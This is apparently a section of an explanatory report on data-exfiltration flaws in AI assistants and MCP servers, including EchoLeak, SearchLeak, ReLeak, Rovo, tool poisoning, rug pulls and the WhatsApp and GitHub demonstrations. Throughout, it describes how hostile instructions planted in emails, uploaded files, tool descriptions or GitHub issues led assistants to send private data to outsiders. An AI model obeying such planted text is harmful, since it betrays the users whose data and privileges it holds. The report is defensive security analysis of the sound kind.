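Aim Labs proposed a new term for what happened, "LLM scope violation". Ravia defines it as instructions from an untrusted source making a model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. A precise name might help people develop a specific defence. Programmers had long known about buffer overflows, a broad family of memory errors, but naming one type, the stack overflow, helped them develop a defence against it. Aim Security also sold a product to block scope violations, so it had a commercial reason to define the category.

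Willison (2025), in a post on *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, saw EchoLeak as another result of the familiar failure to separate instructions from data. He disagreed that it was a new pattern or needed its own term.

*The Confused Deputy*, by Norm Hardy, describes a similar, much older problem at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that turns code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory that also held the billing records. A user asked the compiler to save some output and gave the name of the billing file. The user presumably had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

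A confused deputy is a program that is induced to use its legitimate rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Copilot closely fits this description in EchoLeak because it used the employee's rights on behalf of a stranger. Ravia compares the model to a program that lends its higher privileges to a less privileged one, which is close to Hardy's example. RoyChowdhury and colleagues had already applied the term to Copilot in 2024, before anyone found EchoLeak.

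The older term is also more useful because it covers false answers and unwanted actions, while "scope violation" covers only the misuse of trusted data. "Scope" is unhelpful too, since it already refers to what an access token allows, and EchoLeak did not depend on exceeding a token's scope. Aim Labs' definition does usefully draw attention to the origin of each piece of text, which a defence could track.

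Hardy's remedy for the compiler was to make each request carry its own authority. The user would give the compiler a permission for one particular output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no permission for it to give. This works because the compiler's programmers know which output belongs to the user and which to the company. A language model differs from the compiler because it draws on everything in its context at once, so the software around it can't reliably determine whether Joan's question or the stranger's email led to a particular request.

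David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of anyone whose text it processes, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, Joan's assistant would lose access to the contracts as soon as it read the stranger's email, and EchoLeak would have failed. The assistant would also lose that access when it read a real email from Carrow Hospital, so it couldn't compare the hospital's complaint with the contract for her.

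## What have the flaws disclosed in 2026 shown?

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025, but researchers kept finding other ways to extract a company's data through its AI assistant. Three flaws disclosed in 2026 affected products that companies were already using. SearchLeak and ReLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, and an unnamed flaw affected Rovo, the assistant Atlassian builds into its task tracker Jira and its document system Confluence. Companies that sell security products found all three flaws, and they took data only in their own tests.

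### What the victim had to do

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, reports that one click on a link could make Copilot's enterprise search look through the victim's mailbox, calendar and files and send what it found to an attacker. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so checking the domain before clicking would not have warned the victim. The attacker could reach anything the victim could open. Varonis points out that mailboxes often hold one-time sign-in codes, which could let the attacker into the victim's other accounts.

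Microsoft had repaired the flaw by then. Its record, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), is dated 4 June and describes the problem as fully mitigated, with no action needed from customers.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a test in which a user uploaded a document containing hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organize some Jira tickets. Rovo then sent tickets and Confluence documents to an outside website without asking for approval. The attack could also have reached data from any other service connected to Rovo.

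In the version of this attack that PromptArmor demonstrated, the user had to pick up the attacker's file and upload it, so PromptArmor's label "zero-click" doesn't quite fit. The label would fit if the hostile text arrived in a support ticket from outside the company, which PromptArmor says could also happen.

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three attacks on Copilot on 3 December. It comes from Cato AI Labs, the team that found EchoLeak when it was called Aim Labs. Each attack needed only an email from a stranger and an ordinary question from the user. As in EchoLeak, Copilot's search retrieves the unread email to answer the question. To send data out, one attack used images in Copilot's answers, another used documents that Copilot creates, and the third used its code interpreter, a tool for running short programs.

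*Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press account, reports that in tests of the document route, Microsoft's servers sent the data out one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the document. Joan could read a normal answer and close her laptop, and the servers would still send out the Carrow Hospital contract terms minutes later.

The table sets these flaws beside others from earlier sections.

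| Flaw | What the user had to do | Data in reach | Kind of weakness | Vendor's response | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, August 2024 | Ask about the material, then click a link in the answer | Messages the user could read, including private channels | Prompt injection and an unsafe link | Slack patched it on the day of publication | Slack had no evidence of any |
| EchoLeak, Copilot, June 2025 | Ask an ordinary question | Anything in Copilot's context | Prompt injection and gaps in output filters | Microsoft fixed it on its servers | None known |
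| Confidential-email fault, Copilot Chat, early 2026 | Ask about the topic of a labelled email | The user's own labelled mail | Code error, with no attacker | Microsoft changed the configuration on its side | Does not apply |
| SearchLeak, Copilot, June 2026 | Click one link | Mail, calendar and files the user could open | Prompt injection and two familiar web flaws | Microsoft fixed it on its servers before publication | None known |
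| Word file flaw, Copilot, July 2026 | Use Copilot with a hostile document | The test altered figures and did not steal data | Prompt injection that copies itself | Two patches left the underlying flaw in place | Researcher's demonstration only |
| Rovo, August 2026 | Upload a file and ask an ordinary question | Jira, Confluence and connected services | Prompt injection and an unrestricted web tool | Atlassian acknowledged the report; no fix at publication | None reported |
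| ReLeak, Copilot, December 2026 | Ask an ordinary question | Anything Copilot could reach with the user's rights | Prompt injection and three unsafe outbound paths | Microsoft fixed all three on its servers | None known |

The evidence for these entries varies. Microsoft confirmed SearchLeak in its record, and its advisory credits Varonis researcher Dolev Taler. The public evidence for the Rovo entry is PromptArmor's account and screenshots. Atlassian gave the report a case number and thanked the firm, but that doesn't confirm the findings.

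### Old web flaws with a mailbox behind them

Two of the three weaknesses in SearchLeak did not involve AI, and Varonis sums up the finding as "classic bugs, new context". One was a timing error in how a web page handled output. The other was server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a trusted server to make a request on their behalf. Request forgery is another confused deputy problem, and security teams have dealt with it for more than a decade.

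An assistant makes a leak more serious because it decides what is on the page. Suppose a company's search page has a flaw that lets an outsider learn a few words of whatever the page displays. On an older search page, those words would come from a search an employee typed herself, and the outsider could only hope she typed something interesting. If the outsider can also instruct an assistant, they can choose the search and use the same flaw to read her mailbox a few words at a time.

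Developers who once treated such a flaw as a nuisance may therefore need to reconsider it when they add an assistant to the page. Varonis recommends that companies review the lists of sites a page may load content from, and look for trusted services that will contact an outside address on request. Only Microsoft can do this for Copilot's own pages.

In the official record, Microsoft also files SearchLeak under command injection, a category that long predates language models, and describes it in one sentence that mentions neither a prompt nor a link. VPN Central's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaws That Could Expose Sensitive Data* describes other Copilot flaws from 2026 in similarly general terms. Such records make it hard to tell which flaws involve prompt injection, and therefore to count them.

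### Repairs that customers don't make

Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could repair SearchLeak and ReLeak for every customer without anyone installing an update. This removes one of the oldest problems in software security, which is that some customers never install updates. Joan's IT department would have had the SearchLeak repair by the end of June without doing anything.

But her company also had to wait for Microsoft to repair the flaws, usually without knowing it. Cato reported its three findings between 29 July and 20 August. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), Microsoft repaired the code interpreter on 17 September, the document route on 11 November, and the image route on 15 November. The first repair took four to seven weeks and the other two took roughly 12 to 16, depending on when Cato reported each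 finding.

Microsoft took about eight months to fix CoSnitch, a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot. Varonis reported it in December 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in mid-August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. The fix for EchoLeak took about four months. These few cases are too varied to give a typical repair time, and Microsoft may have had partial protections in place before the final fixes.

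Vendors have good reason to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed, since a public warning would also tell attackers where to look. But some customers might have switched off the feature for a few months if they had known. Customers also can't test the repair as they could test an update on their own machines, so they have to take the vendor's word that the problem is gone.

PromptArmor published a flaw in Rovo while the product was still vulnerable, after the vendor stopped replying. It had reported the flaw on 23 May and followed up several times over more than two months, but heard nothing after the initial thanks. Publication gave customers a chance to protect themselves, but PromptArmor found that the obvious precaution, having an administrator turn off web search for the whole organization, didn't stop the attack because it left Rovo's tool for opening web pages in place. Customers could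 still disconnect other services from Rovo or stop using it, though neither option would appeal much to a company that had just built its routines around it.

### Similar results after a repair

Both Copilot disclosures resemble earlier ones. Varonis had previously found Reprompt, a one-click attack on the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft received that report in August 2025 and released a patch in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Varonis then used the same entry method for SearchLeak, and was surprised that it worked on the enterprise product despite its additional safeguards.

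EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the image route in ReLeak also got data out in the same way, by sending it through a Microsoft service that the browser trusted. SearchLeak needed a click to do this, but ReLeak, six months later, did not.

It is hard to check whether Microsoft's repairs failed, because the company hasn't published exactly what each one changed. Reprompt and SearchLeak were in different products, so a repair to one may never have covered the other. The Next Web comes close to concluding that the repairs did fail when it counts "three disclosures in six months", each getting past protections that the previous repair should have established, though the three it lists (EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak) span about a year.

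A more likely explanation is that vendors close one outbound path at a time, a pattern Willison described in 2025. ReLeak fits this pattern well. Microsoft repaired three paths on three different dates, although all three attacks began with Copilot following instructions in an email. Faisal reports that Microsoft's protection against injected instructions stopped none of them.

New features make this harder to keep up with. An assistant that only writes answers can leak data through links and images. If it can also create documents, data can leak through the software that processes them in the background, where nobody looking at the answer on the screen would see it. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that the code interpreter has no network traffic in or out, but Cato's researchers sent data from it directly to an outside server.

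Cato concludes that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial reason to take that view, but three working attacks on the same product from the same starting point reasonably support it. Copilot may still have become safer, since the published accounts would look much the same if an attack that once took a day to find now took a month.

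AI agents are also making such attacks easier to find. Cato used them, under its researchers' direction, to write test cases, study why Copilot refused some, and adjust the next attempt. A rise in disclosures could therefore be due as much to easier searching as to weaker products. Criminals can presumably automate the same work.

### Why SearchLeak is critical, medium and high

Severity ratings for SearchLeak differ. Varonis calls it critical, Microsoft rates it medium (6.5 out of 10), and the US National Vulnerability Database rates it high (7.5).

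The "critical" rating that Varonis quoted is Microsoft's own, from a separate scale it uses for its products. The same record also gives the flaw a score of 6.5 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where "critical" starts at 9.0. Varonis quoted Microsoft's rating correctly but left out the less alarming CVSS score.

The two numbers differ because Microsoft and the US database disagree on whether the victim has to do anything. This is one of eight questions CVSS uses to score a flaw, and they agree on the other seven, such as whether an attacker needs an account and how badly the flaw affects confidentiality. Microsoft lists user interaction as "required", while the database lists it as "none". NIST, the US standards institute that runs the database, gives the reason as "User Interaction not identified" in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2026).

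For a flaw of this kind, the formula adds a damage score to an ease-of-attack score and rounds the total up to one decimal place. The damage score is about 3.6 in both versions. The ease-of-attack score is about 2.8 if the victim must act and about 3.9 if not. The totals, just over 6.4 and just under 7.5, round up to the published scores of 6.5 and 7.5.

Microsoft's answer fits the evidence better, because the attack Varonis demonstrated needed a click. The US analysts probably relied on Microsoft's short public description, which doesn't mention a click. They added their score on 8 June, a week before Varonis published its account, according to the history at cvefeed.io in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026).

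The Next Web reports that the US database also gives 6.5. The Next Web may have used the score Microsoft submitted, which the database received first. The new score may also have appeared late, since vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824* (2026), another tracking page, recorded the change from 6.5 to 7.5 only on 19 June.

The US database gives both EchoLeak and SearchLeak a severity score of 7.5, although SearchLeak needed a click and EchoLeak did not. Microsoft gives EchoLeak 9.3 and SearchLeak 6.5, a gap that partly reflects this difference. The need for user interaction may also have affected the scoring of ReLeak. Antipov reports that the score for the code interpreter flaw rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review. Changing user interaction from "required" to "none" could produce exactly that rise, though other changes might too.

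Companies mainly use these scores to decide which updates to install first. There was no update to install for SearchLeak, so the disagreement made little practical difference to Joan's IT department. It matters more to someone who compares products by their scores and might treat a one-point difference as a real difference in danger.

### Has anyone used these flaws against a company?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft that used SearchLeak, the Rovo flaw or ReLeak. Microsoft lists "No" under exploitation in its record for SearchLeak, and The Next Web reports that the company has no evidence of malicious use. According to vuln.today, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also lists exploitation as "none" and hasn't added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited. For ReLeak, Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published.

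The three ReLeak attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot appear to have been tests by researchers at Cato. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarizes a BleepingComputer report, states that the researchers know of no real attacks. Some headlines suggest otherwise. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) appears to call the researchers "hackers", and its longer headline refers to a "new ReLeak campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", although "campaign" in security reporting normally means a series of attacks on real targets.

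In June, headlines about SearchLeak also presented researchers' findings as attacks. *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool* (Fadilpašić, 2026) credits the discovery to Varonis just below the headline. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) mentions security researchers in its summary. A manager who read only the headlines could easily believe that criminals had stolen data from Copilot customers twice in six months.

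News reports can also overstate reassurances. According to the opening summary of Faisal's article, Microsoft stated that no customers were affected by ReLeak. In the body of the article, Cato says only that it knows of none. Cato can't see inside Microsoft's servers or its customers' accounts, so it could be unaware of an attack. Microsoft can see more, but it would have to distinguish the attack from ordinary use, because its own assistant would be searching for files the user was allowed to open.

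The phishing campaign that Barracuda analyzed shows that criminals are interested in the general method. But they used those emails to try to win the reader's trust, not to extract contracts from a mailbox.

A researcher's report can show that a failure was possible in a particular product on a particular date. This is useful, especially when the vendor had promised it couldn't happen, as with the code interpreter. Such a report is much weaker evidence of how reliably the attack worked. An attack that works once in 20 attempts can produce the same screenshots as one that works every time, and the published accounts of these three flaws don't give a success rate.

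The number of reports is not a reliable measure of which assistant is safest, either. Copilot has the most entries in the table, but researchers have good reason to study a product that so many companies use. Microsoft also publishes records of flaws in its online services even when customers do not need to do anything, which it says it does for transparency. A vendor that fixed flaws without disclosing them would have fewer entries, even if its product were less safe.

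The lack of known victims is more reassuring for some of these flaws than for others. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak and ReLeak before the researchers published, so a criminal would have had to find them independently. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor publicly described the flaw. Rovo customers would have learned little from their chats about whether they had been attacked. When PromptArmor reopened the chat after its test, it found the suggested ticket updates but no sign that anything had been sent.

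## What new risks come with MCP servers?

Microsoft could repair ReLeak for every customer because it runs all of Copilot. An MCP connection adds a program that another supplier wrote and often runs. The supplier of Joan's ticket system decides what to write in the tool descriptions her assistant's model reads, when to change them, and what the server does with the data it receives. If something goes wrong at the supplier, the assistant's maker may have nothing to repair in its own product, and Joan's company may not hear about the problem for some time.

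### Hostile tool descriptions

An attacker who runs an MCP server can put hostile instructions in a tool description instead of sending Joan an email. This is called tool poisoning, a term from *MCP Security Notification* (2025) by Invariant Labs, which sells security software for AI agents. The company connected the programming assistant Cursor to a server that offered a tool for adding two numbers. When the user asked for a sum, the model followed hidden instructions in the tool's description. It read the user's login keys and a file of credentials for other services, then passed both to the server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog didn't show the keys.

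A tool description reaches the model whatever Joan asks because, unlike the stranger's email, it doesn't have to turn up in a search.

The MCP client could catch a poisoned description before the model reads it. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of tool poisoning on seven clients. All except Google's Gemini CLI ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five did no static validation, meaning they didn't check descriptions for suspicious content before passing them to the model. Claude Desktop and Cline, a programming assistant, displayed every input in their approval dialogs, but users had to scroll sideways to read the long ones.

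The same model was safer in some clients than in others. Huang and colleagues conclude from this that client choice matters more than model choice. Their results show that the client matters, but they hardly varied the model, so they couldn't compare the two effects.

MCPTox, an earlier benchmark that the paper summarizes, did vary the model. It ran 1,312 malicious test cases, built on 45 live servers, against 20 AI agents. The highest attack success rate was 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. Attacks it didn't refuse may also have failed, because a model can ignore a hostile instruction without refusing it.

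Huang and colleagues also cite a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of them, or about 104. Without knowing how many people use those servers, it is hard to use this figure to estimate the risk to a company like Joan's, which chose two connections from known suppliers.

### Changes after approval

Reading a tool description before approving a server helps only if the description stays the same. Suppose Joan's IT department reads every description from the ticket system's server in January and finds nothing wrong. The supplier can send different ones in June, and her assistant may start using them without asking for approval. Invariant Labs calls such a hostile change a "rug pull". NSA guidance warns that a server users already trust can often gain new capabilities or reach new data without fresh approval, and that users often don't learn of the change.

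Microsoft (2026) describes how this could happen in a finance department. The department's agent checks supplier invoices and uses an outside MCP server to validate bank details. The person responsible for the service approves that server without a separate security review. A later update changes only the tool's description, leaving its name and summary the same. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gathers information on 30 unpaid invoices, includes it in the request to the outside server, and gives the analyst a normal answer.

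The agent has permission to take every step in this account. The analyst is allowed to see the invoices, and the company has approved the server that receives them. Microsoft warns that "no alert may fire in default configurations".

Microsoft says it observed such techniques being used in 2026 against the agents of a growing range of companies. It gives no count and, following its usual disclosure practice, names no victims, so the incidents could be anything from tests to thefts.

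The usual remedy is pinning, in which the client stores a fingerprint of the approved tool description and stops using the tool if the description no longer matches it. Microsoft advises companies to review a changed description as carefully as a change to the agent's own standing instructions. It sells several of the products it recommends for this, but companies can follow the advice without them.

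Suppliers also change descriptions for legitimate reasons, so pinning creates work. A hypothetical company using 15 servers with 20 tools each would have to read 600 changes a year if each description changed twice a year. Pinning also protects only the description, so the operator of a remote server can still change what the program does with the data without changing the description.

### One server can influence the use of another

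The model reads the tool descriptions from all connected servers together, so a malicious description from Joan's ticket system could change how her assistant uses the customer database.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated an attack on an agent connected to two servers. One server let the agent read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a seemingly harmless trivia tool. After the user approved the tool, the attacker's server changed its description to include malicious instructions about the WhatsApp tools. When the agent next sent a message, it sent the user's chat history to the attacker.

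The attack did not require the agent to call the attacker's tool. The data left through WhatsApp, so a company watching for traffic to the attacker's server would have seen nothing. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help because the agent reads messages as the user does, after decryption. The approval dialog showed what looked like a short, ordinary message because the stolen text was out of sight to the right. Running the hostile server in a sandbox would not have helped, since its code did nothing harmful.

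In a second experiment, Invariant Labs removed the hostile server and sent the user a WhatsApp message with instructions for the agent. The attack also worked, but it leaked only the user's contacts, and the researchers found it harder to carry out. They suggest that training may lead models to give less authority to a tool's results than to its description. If so, a hostile server is a more dangerous starting point than a hostile message, though two demonstrations on one client are weak evidence for this.

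Willison considered the WhatsApp demonstration "even more concerning" than the original tool poisoning. It means that even a thorough review of the customer database's server can't assure Joan's company that her assistant will use it safely, because safety also depends on every other server connected at the same time. A company may have good reason to give the customer database a separate assistant with no other servers connected.

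### Trusted servers that carry untrusted text

Even if Joan's ticket server has no malicious code or bugs, it could still pass her assistant a ticket containing an attack, because customers write the tickets. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows what can happen when the same server also has access to private material.

GitHub is a service where programmers store code in repositories, some public and some private. Anyone with an account can file a bug report, called an issue, on a public repository. In the demonstration, the researchers filed a hostile one on a public repository that held a simple game. The owner then asked Claude Desktop, running the Claude 4 Opus model, to look at the open issues. Claude read the private repositories and published what it found in the public one. This included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.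 (The researchers had set up the account and its contents for the test.)

Claude Desktop asks for approval of each tool call by default. Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "always allow" and stop looking.

Invariant Labs emphasizes that this is "not a flaw in the GitHub MCP server code itself", and heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reports that the attack used no bug in the server. The NSA puts more weight on the user granting the server's tools blanket rights over both public and private repositories. Its summary attributes the leak to "malicious or compromised tools", but in the demonstration the tools were genuine and only the GitHub issue was malicious.

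Either of two changes would probably have prevented the leak. Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own product can enforce. The user could also have turned on the server's read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from publishing anything through GitHub. Only about 17% of users had turned it on, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

GitHub added a different safeguard in August 2025. The server now scans tool calls that involve public repositories and blocks credentials such as passwords and access tokens (GitHub, 2025). This is free and needs no effort from the user. But the scan looks for secrets with a recognizable form, so it presumably would not have blocked the salary and the moving plans.

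### A Slack server that nobody maintains

Limiting a server to one private destination can fail too. When Anthropic launched MCP, it published an example Slack server for developers, which is separate from the MCP server that Slack now runs itself. An administrator could restrict the example server so that an agent could post only in a single private channel. Letting the agent post there without asking seemed safe, since only colleagues would see the message.

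Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* found that data could still leave the company through link previews. Slack fetches the page behind a link to show a preview, and Anthropic's Slack server left previews on. An agent that had read a hostile document could be misled into posting a link containing confidential text, and Slack's request for the preview then sent that text to an outside website. In demonstrations with Claude Code and Claude Desktop, this leaked a programmer's secret key and a message from another channel.

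A small change that turns previews off would fix the flaw, but Anthropic didn't make it. The researcher reported the flaw on 27 May 2025, and two days later Anthropic archived the server and stopped maintaining it. According to Embrace The Red, it is unclear whether the report prompted this. The server still had more than 14,000 downloads a week, though many of them may have been automated.

The NSA notes that many popular MCP servers, including some that handle files and office software, no longer have active maintainers. It recommends choosing supported projects. Embrace The Red recommends using the product vendor's own server. If Joan's company had installed Anthropic's Slack server in early 2025, it would have needed to notice that the server had been archived and switch to another.

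### Asana's mixing of customers' data

Asana, a maker of project management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could query their Asana data through AI assistants. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could show one company's data to MCP users at other companies. It took the server offline from 5 to 17 June, according to Lyons in *The Register*. The incident involved no attack on Asana and no prompt injection.

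The code of a shared remote server has to keep each customer's data separate on every request. Asana's code failed to do this, and the company has not explained exactly how. In a notice to customers quoted by UpGuard (2025), Asana said the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information from your Asana domain". Nudge Security reports that the data at risk included tasks, project details, comments and uploaded files. Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers.

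TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* says that the exposure was limited to each user's access scope. This presumably means the data that the affected company's own MCP users could reach, since users at another company should have had no access.

Asana was slower to disclose the flaw in its MCP server than to act on it. Copies of its public notices in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) show that the company described the server as "undergoing maintenance" on 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June. Mashable (2025) reports that Asana also contacted customers on 16 June, and carries a statement that Asana's teams "immediately took the MCP server down" on finding the flaw. The shutdown may have been prompt, but if an assistant had placed another firm's project notes in one of Joan's reports in May, she would have had no reason to question them for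 several weeks.

It isn't known how many people saw data they shouldn't have. Asana asked customers to check their logs and AI tool output for other people's data, so finding out depended partly on what each customer had kept.

Ordinary programming errors like this also affect servers that run on the user's own computer. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026) describes a WhatsApp MCP server that accepted commands without checking who sent them, which put the user's messages and files at risk until version 0.2.1 fixed the flaw. Neither fault depends on a language model malfunctioning. Both are bugs in the MCP server, which adds new code with access to existing data.

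### The malicious Postmark package

Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025 it learned that an impostor had published a package called "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public library of code that programmers install. The package was an MCP server that let an AI assistant send email through Postmark, but Postmark had never published an MCP server on npm. Postmark says the impostor "built trust over 15 versions". The next version secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside server.

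OSV's public malware record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), confirms that the postmark-mcp package turned malicious in version 1.0.16. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, so all 15 harmless versions would have been published within about two days. Someone choosing a package in a hurry could take that many versions as a sign of maturity and trust it.

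The package worked as described, so its users had little reason to suspect it. An assistant using it to send password resets, invoices and contract offers would have copied all of them to the attacker. Removing the package stopped further copying, but users also had to replace any credentials that had passed through their email.

Paubox reports 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. This figure is an upper limit on installations rather than a count of victims, because it covers all versions and one company can download a package many times. ThaiCERT credits the security firm Koi Security with finding the first malicious MCP server in actual use, whereas the attacks on WhatsApp and GitHub were demonstrations.

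OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records a later npm package, from June 2026, that posed as the official MCP server for a popular database and sent information about the user's computer to an outsider as soon as the user installed it.

Installation habits make such impostors more effective. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) examined 127 guides to installing MCP servers and found that 73% told readers to run code directly from a web address without checking that nobody had tampered with it.

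### Does MCP make attacks succeed more often?

Maloyan and Namiot also ran the most direct test of whether MCP itself adds danger. They ran 847 attack scenarios, 710 from two existing collections and 137 new, against agents that used five MCP servers. Four handled files, code, a database and Slack, and the fifth was a hostile server built for the test. They then gave the agents equivalent tools through direct connections instead of MCP. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

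Attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time without MCP and 52.8% with it. The gap was widest when one server tried to influence another, where the success rate was 19.7% without MCP and 61.3% with it. The gap was much narrower for hostile text in documents, at 31.2% without MCP and 47.8% with it. The success rate for an attacker who controlled one server also rose with the number of servers, from 58.4% with two to 78.3% with five.

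It isn't clear why the same hostile text works better when it arrives through MCP. Maloyan and Namiot attribute this to servers not being isolated from each other and text not being labeled with its source. But tools that a developer connects directly also share one context, usually without such labels. Some of the difference may come from letting several parties supply tools, which is MCP's purpose, more than from the protocol's message format.

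AttestMCP, a proposed extension to the protocol, would require each server to have a certificate stating what it is allowed to do and each message to carry proof of its sender. Data could pass from one server to another only with the user's approval. In a repeat of the tests with AttestMCP, attack success fell from 52.8% to 12.4%. Most of the attacks that still worked used hostile text in documents the agent had good reason to read, and a certificate can't prevent that.

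Separating servers also has a price, which Maloyan and Namiot measured:

| Data passing between servers | Cross-server attacks that succeeded | Tasks the agent completed |
|---|---|---|
| Always allowed | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Allowed if the user approves | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP is meant to ask the user by default before data passes between servers, so about 31.7% of cross-server attacks should get through. The reported rate is 8.7%, the same as when all such transfers are blocked. If the tests blocked them all, the 12.4% figure is for an agent that fails at more than a third of its tasks. The tests also relied on the assumption that users read each approval request carefully, and nobody tried to design attacks to get around the extension. So 12.4% is probably closer to the best case than to what a company would see.

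These numbers are also old. All three models date from 2024, and the study analysed the specification of December 2024. Huang and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they compared clients and did not repeat this experiment. None of the tests described here used the models companies are running at the end of 2026. A newer model may follow hostile text less often, so the comparison between conditions is more useful than any single percentage.

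### What the "92%" figure counts

VentureBeat reported "a 92% probability of exploitation" for a company that uses ten MCP plugins, another name for servers. The number comes from Pynt, which sells security testing, and doesn't measure attacks.

Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* scored 281 MCP setups on two traits: whether each accepted input from untrusted sources, and whether it could do something sensitive, such as running code or changing files. Pynt reports that 13% had the first trait, 72% had the second, and the 9% with both were counted as high-risk. The 92% figure estimates how often ten servers together would have both traits somewhere among them. It doesn't measure how often attacks occur over a given period or how often they succeed, although Pynt did show that attacks could work on some real setups.

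The 92% estimate is also hard to reproduce. A dangerous combination needs at least one server that accepts untrusted input. If 13% of servers do, ten picked at random will include at least one about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰), so the chance of a dangerous combination can't be higher than that. Yosef didn't disclose the formula, according to the article *MCP Poses Security Risks*. The underlying point is sound, since each added server can supply the trait that the others lack, and it matches what Maloyan and Namiot found. But the estimate doesn't mean there is a 92% chance of a break-in.

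### Is the protocol at fault, or the way people use it?

Maloyan and Namiot argue that MCP's weaknesses are architectural and that the protocol has to change, because repairing one server doesn't stop the next one from claiming powers it shouldn't have. Invariant Labs took a similar view of tool poisoning and wanted the protocol, the servers and the clients all to address it. However, it wrote that the GitHub case should be fixed in the agent system as a whole.

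The November 2025 version of the MCP specification itself states that the protocol cannot enforce consent or safety on its own (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It says developers "should" build consent and access controls into their applications, a word that marks a recommendation in technical standards.

The maintainers explained their reasons more fully in a March 2026 post about annotations, which are optional labels that indicate, for instance, whether a tool only reads data or can delete things. The Model Context Protocol treats every label as a hint, because the operator of a hostile server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files. A company that needs a guarantee should get it from network controls or a sandbox. The maintainers also argue that a tool's danger depends on what else the agent is connected to in the same session, so no label on a single tool can show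 whether it is safe.

This is convincing as far as it goes. No protocol can make a dishonest program honest. But a protocol can require something of the honest ones, and buyers can then hold their suppliers to it. The specification could, for example, oblige every client to ask again when a tool description changes. Whether that would have helped differs a good deal between the cases:

| Case | Evidence | What would probably have stopped it | Could a protocol rule help? |
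|---|---|---|---|
| Changed description in a finance agent | Microsoft's account, no named victim | New approval when a description changes | Yes |
| WhatsApp | Demonstration | New approval, or limits on data passing between servers | Yes |
| GitHub | Demonstration | Read-only access, or one repository per session | A little |
| Anthropic's Slack server | Demonstration | Turning off link previews | No |
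| Asana | Asana's own disclosure | Correct separation of customers | No |
| Postmark package | Malicious software in circulation | Checking who published the package | Perhaps, with verified publishers |

A protocol rule would help most in two of the cases, but one is a demonstration and the other is an account without a named victim. The two cases that involved real companies' data or malicious software came from a programming error and an impostor. The incidents recorded so far therefore favour the maintainers' view. This evidence would be weaker if attackers began to change tool descriptions regularly, as Microsoft suggests they have.

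MCP users disagree about whether its rules should be stricter. According to the maintainers, developers of autonomous agents find confirmation requests a nuisance, while large companies want more labels than MCP offers. GitHub and OpenAI have jointly proposed labels for trust and sensitivity, based on gaps they found in their own use of the protocol.

In its May 2026 guidance, the NSA concludes that MCP's security is "uneven and highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". The agency, unlike most of the firms in this debate, has no product to sell. It compares MCP to early web protocols, which also left much of their security to whoever built on them, and says that organizations have adopted MCP faster than its security model has developed. It advises them to proceed with caution and to add controls that the specification doesn't require, such as filtering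 outgoing connections and checking the inputs to every tool call.

Part of the criticism is now out of date. Maloyan and Namiot's most successful attack had a 67.2% success rate. It used a feature called sampling, which lets a server request text from the client's model. None of the three applications they examined showed users that such requests came from a server. According to the security firm Akamai, the July 2026 specification no longer lets servers send unsolicited prompts and removes some weak authentication methods.

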